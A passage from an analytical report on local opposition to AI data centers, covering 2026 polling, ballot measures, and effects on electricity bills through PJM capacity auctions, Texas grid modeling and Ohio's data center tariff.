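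These studies' findings about who opposes projects are the least reliable to apply to AI compute. Whiter communities fought wind farms more often, but the NAACP is a plaintiff in one of the most prominent disputes over on-site power, concerning xAI's turbines near Memphis. Opposition to air pollution from gas turbines follows different political patterns from opposition to the sight of a wind farm.

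The typical delay of 14 months is a modest addition to a wind project that takes five years. A data center takes only 12 to 18 months to build, so the same delay could double its construction time while chips and customers wait. But data center companies can pay for better lawyers, larger community funds and turbines to generate their own power, and a project with enough slack in its schedule may lose no time. The wind developers who told Nilson and colleagues that they couldn't afford to offer more had thin margins, whereas Meta has committed more than $50 billion to a single campus. If payments can win acceptance anywhere, they should do so for data centers, though the evidence from wind suggests that larger payments alone will not win over residents who feel ignored.

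Cancellations should matter much less for data centers than for wind farms. Good wind sites are fixed, and companies had not sold or passed on their work in 90% of the cancelled wind and solar projects in the Berkeley Lab survey. A data center needs power, land and a fiber connection, which many counties can offer. A refused data center is more like Northern Pass, which moved to Maine after New Hampshire refused it, than like a wind farm that is never built.

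It is uncertain whether neighbors will come to accept data centers as they do turbines. As with wind farms, people who can't stand the noise will probably move out and others will move in. But most of the people Hoen and colleagues surveyed couldn't hear the turbines. Wind farms also rarely triple in size after they open, whereas large data center campuses grow in phases, and each expansion can renew the dispute.

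The Ontario result is mainly a warning to state governments. Some may be tempted to take data center decisions away from counties, since developers expect state agencies to approve more projects. When Ontario took wind farm decisions away from local councils, opponents directed their anger at the provincial government instead, and it then stopped approving new projects throughout the province.

The transmission findings apply most directly to data centers, because many data centers need new transmission lines. The Piedmont Reliability Project, a planned line through Maryland, would mainly serve growing demand from data centers in Northern Virginia, and Maryland landowners and legislators have fought it. Even if a company builds in a county that welcomes it, the line may have to cross counties that don't. On-site gas generation avoids this problem at some sites, but it requires an air permit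 and usually a pipeline, which must also cross landowners' property.

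## Polls, ballots and survey experiments on data centers

Most Americans don't want a data center nearby, and more of them say data centers are bad for the country than good. Data centers therefore don't have the "social gap" that Bell and colleagues described for wind power, which had broad public support but often failed to win local approval. The size of the majority opposed to a nearby data center varies between polls, mostly because the questions differ.

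### How many people object

From March 2 to 18, 2026, Gallup asked Americans about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed it and 27% favored it. Of all respondents, 48% strongly opposed it and 7% strongly favored it. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

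Several other pollsters have asked similar questions. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) covers a survey that YouGov ran for Harvard researchers in November 2025. Global Strategy Group's *Climate Power GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports a poll for Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute published its own survey in *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center did so in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) gives the results of Embold Research's poll of voters for Heatmap Pro.

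| Poll | Date | Sample | How the question differed | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/YouGov | November 2025 | 1,000 adults | One of four kinds of facility "in your area" | 40% | 32% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 1,000 adults | Mentioned AI, no neutral answer | 27% | 71% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 2026 | 1,003 registered voters | "Your community", 22% not sure | 35% | 44% |
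| Virginia | June 2026 | About 3,200 adults | Mentioned AI, had a "no opinion" answer | Under 20% | 65% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 25% chose "neither" | 14% | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro/Embold | August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | "Near their community" | 4% strongly | 75% |

Offering a neutral answer makes a large difference. In an earlier survey round in February and March, Annenberg found 49% opposed, while Gallup found 71% at about the same time. Annenberg let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, whereas Gallup's respondents could only take a side or decline to answer. Annenberg also surveyed people mostly online, so the neutral option may not explain the whole gap.

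The share who strongly oppose a local data center varies little with the wording of the question. It was 48% in Gallup's poll, 45% in the Virginia poll, 44% in Annenberg's summer round and 45% in a Decision Desk poll that TechRadar covered. It is therefore safer to say that a little under half of Americans strongly oppose a local data center than to cite any poll's figure for total opposition. Strong opponents are also presumably the people most likely to sign a petition or attend a zoning hearing.

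A poll's sponsor also matters. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, cites a 2025 survey by the cooling manufacturer Airedale by Modine in which 45% expected data centers to be good for their community and 19% expected harm.

### Is it NIMBYism?

Gallup describes the public mood as "not in my backyard", and Global Strategy Group calls voters "data center NIMBYs", but the evidence for these labels is thin. Global Strategy Group found 43% of voters in favor of building data centers in the United States and 34% against. In their own community, 35% were in favor and 44% against. On these figures, about one voter in ten changes their answer when asked about their own community.

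Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) tested the idea more directly by offering the NIMBY position as an answer. It found that 8% of respondents supported building AI data centers close to where people live but not near their own community, while 52% did not support building them close to where people live at all. The 8% is a larger share than Krange and colleagues found for Norwegian wind power, but still small.

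Polls also find more opposition than support when they ask about data centers in the country as a whole. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* cites a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which 23% of voters called data center construction good for the country and 48% called it bad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% opposed building data centers rapidly and 57% opposed having one in their community, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

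Naming a short distance in a poll question doesn't reliably raise opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a July poll in which 41% opposed a data center within 3 miles of their home. Opposition was 20 points higher in Annenberg's poll that summer, which used the wording "in your area."

Some of these opinions are loosely held. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March YouGov survey of 2,187 people in which 52% backed a ban at the national, state or county level. But 32% supported a proposed data center in their own county, and about 10% of the sample supported both. One in five voters polled by Global Strategy Group had heard nothing about data centers.

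People who have heard more about data centers tend to view them more negatively. In a January 2026 Pew survey of 8,512 adults, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026)). The gap may arise because people who already dislike data centers read more about them. Still, the industry can't count on undecided people becoming supportive as they learn more.

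### The change during 2026

Because wording affects results so much, comparisons over time are reliable only when a pollster repeats its own question. Several pollsters have done so, and all found support falling. Annenberg's figure for opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, well beyond its 3.5-point margin of error. Strong support in the Heatmap Pro poll fell from 13% to 4% in a year. Pew found more negative views in September than in January, with many people still unsure (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

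Virginia has the longest polling record, and it matters most because the state has had large data centers for years. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters told the Washington Post-Schar School poll that they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. In 2026, 35% said so. Comfort fell by 44 points among Democrats. Support for tax breaks for projects that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% to 37%. The 2026 poll covered 1,101 registered voters, according to Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026).

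Evidence from Virginia suggests that neighbors don't get used to data centers as they do to wind turbines, or at least haven't so far. Zhang and Siddiki's *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* reports that people in northern Virginia, who have lived near data centers for many years, are resisting new ones. The number of data centers in the state has also kept growing, so residents may be reacting to the total rather than to any single site.

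Public First polled 15 large countries and found that Americans were the least likely to support more AI data centers, at 26%, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*. Support was about 30% among British, German and French voters, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. A company that moves a project from the United States to Britain, Germany or France will therefore not find much more public support, but it would in India or Nigeria.

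### Reasons people give

In April Gallup asked members of its web panel an open-ended question about data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% named pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, population growth or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about higher bills and other costs. Most of the rest objected to AI itself. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

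Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026) reports that 39% of people surveyed in January said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, while 4% said mostly good. More people also said bad than good for home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life nearby (30% to 6%). Good led only for jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%), the two benefits that developers talk about most.

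People rank their worries about data centers differently depending on how pollsters ask. Respondents to Gallup's open-ended question mentioned water and energy equally often. When Clark and colleagues asked people to name their biggest environmental concern, 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Higher utility bills were the top concern among voters polled by Global Strategy Group.

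The Harvard researchers looked at what predicts opposition instead of asking people to explain it. About two thirds of their respondents expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, but Axios reports that expectations about a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. People may mostly dislike the prospect of a very large, noisy building but cite electricity bills because that objection is concrete and respectable.

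Researchers disagree about whether the opposition is specific to data centers. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, says in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. In that survey, data centers were less popular than car factories and warehouses but far more popular than petrochemical plants, which 52% opposed.

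University of Virginia researchers ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that people opposed data centers even more than nuclear plants. Distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government drove the opposition, rather than proximity. Respondents also expected few local jobs. According to UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill or a warehouse, but judge the AI industry when they consider a data center. The researcher Maura Austin told Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

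Annenberg's results fit this only in part. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. People who used AI heavily were much more hopeful about it, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who never used it. So growing fear of AI can't explain the rise in opposition. Distrust of the companies could, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still not believe what its owner promises a county board. It is also possible that both universities' results were accurate when they were collected, and that people stopped seeing data centers as ordinary industrial buildings between November 2025 and the following autumn.

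### Party, region and distance

Opposition crosses party lines but is more common among Democrats than Republicans. Adding up the published breakdown in Gallup (2026), 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, and 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. The gap seems to be growing. In the poll that asked about a 3-mile radius, opposition rose between January and July from 33% to 53% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters.

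Opponents in both parties give similar reasons. When the Virginia researchers asked opponents to explain in their own words why they were opposed, "water" and "power" were the two most common terms among both Democrats and Republicans, though Democrats mentioned the environment much more often.

Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between cities and rural areas, or by age, race, education or income. Opposition was somewhat higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) and West (63%). Annenberg did find a gap by age, with 70% of people under 30 opposed compared with 57% of those 65 and older, the reverse of the usual pattern for new technology.

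The best evidence on people who live near data centers comes from Global Strategy Group, which used Heatmap's records to group voters by data center activity and opposition in their county. Nationally, 39% of voters had a favorable view of data centers and 35% an unfavorable one. In rural counties where a project had met opposition, the figures were 34% and 46%. Views were close to the national figures in counties with data centers already running, counties with a project on the way, and contested suburbs and cities.

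This suggests that local fights over data centers, rather than the buildings themselves, turn rural voters against them. But the rural group had only 272 interviews, for a margin of error of about 6 points, and the comparison is partly circular. Global Strategy Group counted a county as contested if opponents had been active there, so worse opinion in those counties is unsurprising. Counties are also large, and most residents of a county with a data center can't see or hear it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of neighboring precincts like the one Stokes made for Ontario.

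### The 2026 ballots

Opponents of data centers began taking the issue to voters in 2026. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, links the trend to the Maine governor's veto of a statewide moratorium, after which communities turned to ballot measures. In early April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed five local measures in four states. By the November 3 midterms there had been at least 50 in 13 states. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reports that voters had decided 47 of them by November 4 and chose tighter control in 46, either by passing a restriction or by rejecting a proposal to encourage data centers. The exception was in North Dakota.

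The ballot measures differ a lot in strength. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists outright prohibitions, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use, requirements for voter approval and advisory measures that only urge officials to act. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents voted 66% to 34% to require the city to get voters' approval before it creates a tax incremental district worth $10 million or more. Such a district uses a project's future property taxes to pay for its infrastructure. The rule doesn't mention data centers, and a developer that pays for its own roads and pipes could still build one there.

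Most places never vote on a data center, because a vote happens only if someone puts the question on the ballot. The figure of 46 out of 47 therefore doesn't measure the share of American towns that would refuse one.

Residents can't always force a vote on data center decisions. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In a Texas county with no zoning, there is no rezoning decision for residents to overturn.

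Where the law allows a vote, opponents need to be numerous and organized to get one. In Wilmington, Ohio, they needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor. Campaigners in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. In Frederick County, Maryland, they needed 15,611 and handed in 21,029 valid ones. Unlike Joplin, Frederick County may get a vote, because its opposition was stronger or better organized. People don't collect signatures in towns that are content with a data center or have never had one proposed.

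Ballot results also leave out some of the opponents' victories. In Mason, Michigan, the city council voted 4 to 2 to repeal its data center ordinance rather than send it to the ballot. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the same ordinance again at its next meeting, whereas a referendum would have suspended it for five months.

The 46 results are also not independent. Twenty-one of the municipalities that voted were in Ohio, where a campaign called Conserve Ohio helped many of them write their ballot language.

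Even a random sample of towns would probably have voted heavily against data centers, though. If around 70% of people who take a side are opposed, nearly every town will have a majority against, just as a party with 70% of the national vote would win almost every district. The count of measures therefore confirms the direction of the polls but adds little about the size of the majority. In the places that voted, the majority did side with the people who go to hearings, which rules out a democratic deficit there.

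In an NBC exit poll that Whalen cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combines the two subjects, and the answers don't show which way either one influenced votes.

Local officials have responded quickly. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the election, although it had no applications for one. A moratorium like this delays no existing project, but it rules out the city as an alternative site for developers. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Memphis, the home of xAI's Colossus sites, acted before the election. An 18-month pause failed in its city council on a 6–6 tie, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5.

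### What might change people's minds

Several pollsters have asked about data centers both with and without a stated benefit, and the answers differ greatly. In January 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor found 31% in favor of AI data centers in their local community and 44% opposed. When he added that property taxes would fall by 10%, support rose to 59% and opposition fell to 18%, according to Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). Net support (support minus opposition) rose 54 points.

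In Global Strategy Group's polling, specifying clean energy instead of fossil fuels moved respondents from 9 points net opposed to 31 points net in favor. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that opposition among 1,007 likely voters was 57% for a data center with no AI-specific rules and 38% for one with safety guardrails. In a POLITICO poll, a hypothetical $50 cost increase raised opposition to almost 60%, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*.

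The Rainey Center, a policy group, asked people how much particular promises would change their view of data centers. A promise to recycle water gained 31 points, community benefits 28, and the companies' pledge to protect other customers from higher electricity bills 22 (Rainey Center). People are bad at predicting how their views will change, so these numbers are useful mainly for ranking the promises.

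Most of these results come from groups with a stake in the answer, including Climate Power's result in favor of clean energy. Respondents also had to assume that the benefit would arrive, which many people doubt. In Climate Power's March poll, only 16% agreed that data centers bring in tax revenue that lowers residents' tax bills. Shor's respondents were therefore reacting to a promise that few of them would believe from a developer. Voters in the Global Strategy Group poll distrusted AI companies by a net 27 points and technology companies by 18, but trusted their local elected officials by a net 11.

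The energy result is a problem for the largest sites. Respondents opposed projects with new gas or diesel generators next to the data center by a net 18 points, and supported projects with new wind and solar by a net 39 points. A company that chooses gas for speed, as xAI did at Colossus 2, is building one of the least popular versions of the project.

The Virginia researchers asked the 2,642 people in their sample who didn't already support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, and it rose with income, to $50,000 for households earning more than $150,000. For 22%, either the rebate would have to exceed $1 million or no amount would be enough.

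The researchers estimate that paying everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, and they call public support costly. For a frontier site it looks cheap, at less than half a percent of the $50 billion that Meta has committed to Hyperion. If half of the non-supporters really did switch at $10,000, close to 60% of residents would be in favor, but the 22% would remain and could still sue. It is also easy to name a price in a survey, so fewer people might switch in practice.

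Few studies have randomly assigned people to different versions of a data center project. The Virginia team ran one such experiment, with four conditions, to learn which kinds of community investment people prefer. It measured opinion before and after, but its overview of the work gives no effect sizes. The other, Heering and Voeten's German study *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, showed people hypothetical data centers with varying features. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Reminding people about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing, barely raised support. Offering neighbors cheaper electricity may therefore not be enough for an American company to win support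 in Germany.

No published experiment seems to vary how secretive the developer is, although secrecy is the easiest thing for a company to change. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir 2026) argues that these agreements, along with hidden ownership and rushed approvals, make residents suspicious of projects they might otherwise only have had questions about. The paper draws this argument from a workshop at Caltech and does not test it, but it is consistent with Hoen and colleagues' findings on fair procedure and wind farms.

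Companies have started to offer more, including community funds, credits on household electricity bills, an end to non-disclosure agreements and a pledge to protect other customers from higher bills. Only 15% of the people the Rainey Center surveyed thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law. Some developers are instead suing places that refuse them, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

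No good evidence yet shows that any of these offers has changed a vote. A test would need ballots in similar towns, some with an offer and some without. The closest example of success is Jay, Maine, a town of about 4,600 people that lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed. Third Way's *No Free Ride* describes the $550 million data center planned there, with more than 100 permanent jobs, and the town approved it. The governor vetoed the statewide moratorium partly to protect the project. Jay had an empty mill and a budget shortfall, so the promised tax revenue was credible and little else was competing for the site. A farming county with a sound budget has much less reason to accept the same offer.

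## Electricity bills and water use

Opponents of data centers most often cite their electricity and water use. Developers reply that a big customer lowers everyone's rates and that modern cooling needs little water. Electricity records mostly support the developers up to 2024, but since then residents of the mid-Atlantic have had good reason to complain about their bills. Data centers use very little of the country's water, though in a few places one company's site takes a large share of the local supply.

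### How a new customer changes the average rate

Much of the cost of an electricity system is fixed. A power line costs about the same however much electricity flows through it. In a rate case, a state commission decides the total a utility may collect to cover its operating costs and earn a return on the value of its equipment. The commission then divides that total among households, businesses and industry. Households pay their part mostly through a charge per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

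Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kWh, a year, so its fixed costs average 10 cents per kWh. A 1 GW data center running at 80% of its maximum load adds about 7 TWh a year. If serving it adds $500 million a year in fixed costs, the average falls to about 8.8 cents ($1.5 billion spread over 17 TWh). If serving it adds $900 million, the average rises to about 11.2 cents. The average stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $700 million, or 10 cents for each of the 7 billion new kWh.

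Households can pay more even when the average rate falls. If the new cost is $500 million and the utility attracts the data center with a special rate of 6 cents per kWh, the data center pays $420 million. The other customers have to cover the remaining $1.08 billion, which raises the rate on their 10 TWh to 10.8 cents. If the utility spends the money and the data center never opens, those customers owe the full $1.5 billion, or 15 cents per kWh.

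Some technology companies get special electricity rates. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a survey of earlier research that received funding from Google's philanthropic arm, describes a report that accuses utilities of giving these companies deep discounts in confidential contracts. The report also accuses utilities of labeling new power lines as reliability upgrades, which all customers pay for, when they built the lines for a data center. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to resist such projects. Another analysis covered in the survey found that utilities in seven PJM states charged their customers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers.

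The same review cites a study that found the opposite in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, where a typical 100 MW data center paid about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Both findings could be right, since state commissions divide costs differently.

### Rates up to 2024

The national record through 2024 doesn't support the claim that data centers raised household bills. According to the American Public Power Association, an analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, and generally rose in states where demand shrank. Utilities spent mostly on replacing old poles, wires and transformers, which they would have had to do anyway, and extra sales spread that expense over more electricity.

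Data center companies may have picked states where power was cheap and likely to stay cheap. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, 2026) tried to rule this out with a map of the interstate highways that the federal government planned in 1947. The length of planned highway in a state helps predict how many data centers it attracted. They argue that, after adjusting for population and economic output, this length should affect electricity prices only through data centers.

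Three researchers estimate that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its residential rates by about 0.4%. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew 160% between 2019 and 2024, implying a cut of about 6%. The highway map they used to predict where data centers are is only a weak predictor, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two of the researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund. But Virginia's rates rose at about the average pace even though data centers use over 20% of its electricity, which suggests that data centers had not pushed up rates much by 2024.

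Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, concluded in 2024 that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them at the time, but warned that this might not last. It estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to the bill of a typical customer of Dominion, the state's largest utility, by 2040.

Statewide averages can hide price increases near data centers. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in retail rates across a subset of counties after their first data center arrived. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, summarizes a University of Southern California study of individual points on the grid. The study found that in the year after a first data center opened, the part of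 the wholesale price that reflects crowded power lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or less than a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide, and by much more in the regions where they cluster. Household rates can still fall, because households pay for the grid as well as wholesale power. More demand makes wholesale power more expensive but spreads the cost of the grid over more electricity sales. Whether a household's bill rises depends on which effect is larger.

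The balance probably began to shift in 2025. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* covers only years when the grid still had spare capacity, as Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates* points out. Berkeley Lab's July 2026 update found that average US rates rose 2.6% after inflation from 2024 to 2025 (Utility Dive, 2026). Since 2019, residential rates have risen 33% before inflation and industrial rates 27%. Storm repairs, wildfire costs and gas prices account for a good part of the rise. Berkeley Lab also found that growth went with lower rates, with PJM the one regional exception, according to E3.

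### The PJM capacity auctions

PJM, whose grid serves about 67 million people, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. The price is the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day, in dollars per MW-day. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) traces the price's rise over five auctions. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of each auction's total is due to data centers.

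| Delivery year, June to May | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Capacity for a household that needs 2 kilowatts at the grid's busiest hours cost about $21 a year at the first of these prices and would cost about $237 at the last, an increase of roughly $18 a month. Some households pay less because their utilities have their own power plants or long-term contracts and, as Power Magazine notes, don't pay the auction price for that supply.

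Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four PJM auctions, according to BTW Media. In Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*, Joseph Bowring, who runs Monitoring Analytics, said the data centers weren't paying this themselves: "This is a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint."

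The monitor compares the actual cost of each auction with what it would have been with data centers left out of the demand forecast. Almost all of the recent growth in that forecast comes from data centers. PJM (2025) attributed to them nearly 5,100 MW of a 5,250 MW increase in a single year. But the comparison holds the supply of power plants fixed. Without data centers, some old plants might have closed and prices might have risen anyway, though surely by less.

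The cost attributed to data centers fell from one auction to the next because a price cap in the last three auctions limited how far extra demand could raise the price, not because data centers needed less power. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, according to Utility Dive.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that customers are paying for 2027/28 is for data centers that had not yet been built but might open by then. Some of that forecast demand will probably never appear, in which case households are paying to reserve power plants that no one will need. PJM expected stricter vetting to lower its next forecast, but the July 2026 auction used a forecast peak about 2,000 MW higher than the previous auction's.

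High prices should attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted few. PJM (2026) reported that the July auction ended 6,831 MW short of what reliability requires. The auction drew only about 525 MW of new capacity. New Jersey's investigation attributes the lack of new plants to obstacles to building them quickly and to investors' doubts about whether the data centers will be built and how PJM will change its rules.

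High capacity prices do little to slow AI companies directly. At $325 per MW-day, capacity for a 1 GW site would cost about $119 million a year, a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars that its buildings and chips cost. High prices affect the AI buildout mainly through politics, because governors and regulators answer to the 67 million people who pay the same price.

Capacity costs are also only part of the increase in power prices. Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per MWh in the first seven months of 2026, up 46% from a year earlier, according to Utility Dive (2026). The monitor attributed $10.48 of that to data centers through the capacity market. Even if all $10.48 had been new in 2026, it would explain less than a third of the increase. The figure excludes any effect data centers had on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges, so their full share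 is larger, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What more building would cost in Texas

Texas has no capacity auction, so heavy demand raises the price of electricity itself. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if 371 announced Texas projects, totaling 38.9 GW, all opened by 2030. That capacity is a small part of the 474 GW queue that the governor has ordered the state to audit.

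In the study's main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents per kWh more from May to October. A home that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay an extra $16.40 each month. About 68% of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and 32% from charges for new transmission lines. A rule that makes data centers pay for their own grid connection would therefore leave most of the increase in place.

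The estimated increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents, depending on the weather in the model year. If only a quarter of the announced load comes online, the wholesale part of the increase is still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load. Stopping some of the projects would therefore save households less than a proportional share of the cost.

The location of data centers in Texas affects the grid much more than it affects bills. Without new infrastructure, 5 GW of data centers near Houston would leave 34.5 GWh of demand unserved over the season. The same 5 GW at Childress, a small town in northwest Texas, would leave 18.7 TWh unserved, more than 500 times as much. New plants and lines could meet the demand, at a yearly cost ranging from $137 million near Austin to $252 million at Childress. But wholesale prices across the system rise by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh wherever the data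 centers go. If residents near Austin drove a project out to Childress, the project would need nearly twice the grid investment, and Texas households would save almost nothing.

Letting developers put gas plants next to the data centers cuts the increase for households to 0.92 cents. Local opponents face an awkward choice, because this arrangement raises electricity bills the least but puts the most exhaust near the neighbors. Respondents in the Global Strategy Group poll disliked projects with gas generators on site.

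### Ohio's tariff for data centers

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for very big electricity customers. It is meant to keep other customers from paying for what a utility builds to serve a data center that never opens. The best-documented example comes from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, where peak demand has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years.

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped accepting data center requests because it couldn't tell how they would affect its grid, according to Utility Dive. Fifty customers were asking for a combined 30 GW. On July 9, 2025, the state's regulator ordered a tariff based on a settlement between AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025).

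AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. Each customer must pay for at least 85% of the power it requested, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up. It must also pay for a study of each request, prove that it can afford its obligations, and pay an exit fee if it cancels. Data centers that already had service or a contract are exempt for now.

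The queue shrank almost immediately. AEP (2025) counted 38 GW of requests that September, but developers had paid the study fee for only 13 GW. By 2026 the total had fallen to about 5.6 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. An AEP Ohio official credited the tariff with separating real projects from "tire kickers."

Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagrees and thinks AEP's figures were inflated from the start, with the company only now admitting the true demand. The totals don't show how much of the missing 24 GW was never real and how much belonged to developers who went elsewhere.

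The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the tariff, argues in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that some developers have stayed in Ohio but generate their own power instead of using the grid. A connection through AEP and PJM can take four to five years, while an on-site gas turbine can start in 12 to 18 months, so a company in a hurry will pay more for its own power. That is plausible, but on-site gas can be slow too, as the idle halls at Meta's Prometheus site show.

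The 85% rule costs a frontier AI company little, because a building full of expensive chips will use most of its power anyway. A speculator with no tenant would have to pay for years for electricity that nobody uses. The tariff should therefore help the largest builders by deterring speculators. Even so, AEP's 2025 forecast had the new data centers starting to draw power only in 2031.

Other states have gone further than Ohio or acted earlier in the process. An Oregon law requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. Delaware paused all new connections above 25 MW while it wrote its own tariff, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. While it lasts, such a pause has the same effect as a moratorium but doesn't require a town vote.

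### Federal rules for connecting large customers

Federal rules affect speed more than bills. FERC says the Energy Secretary directed it in October 2025 to consider rules for connecting customers above 20 MW. Its June 2026 orders left the details to each grid operator instead of setting one national rule. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) compares this approach to earlier proceedings that produced acceptable terms with less litigation.

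The drawback of this approach is that the rules will differ from place to place. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that FERC may turn later to utilities outside the regional grids. Much of the Southeast and West has no regional operator, and the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's authority. A developer who finds the new terms too expensive in one region can look in another.

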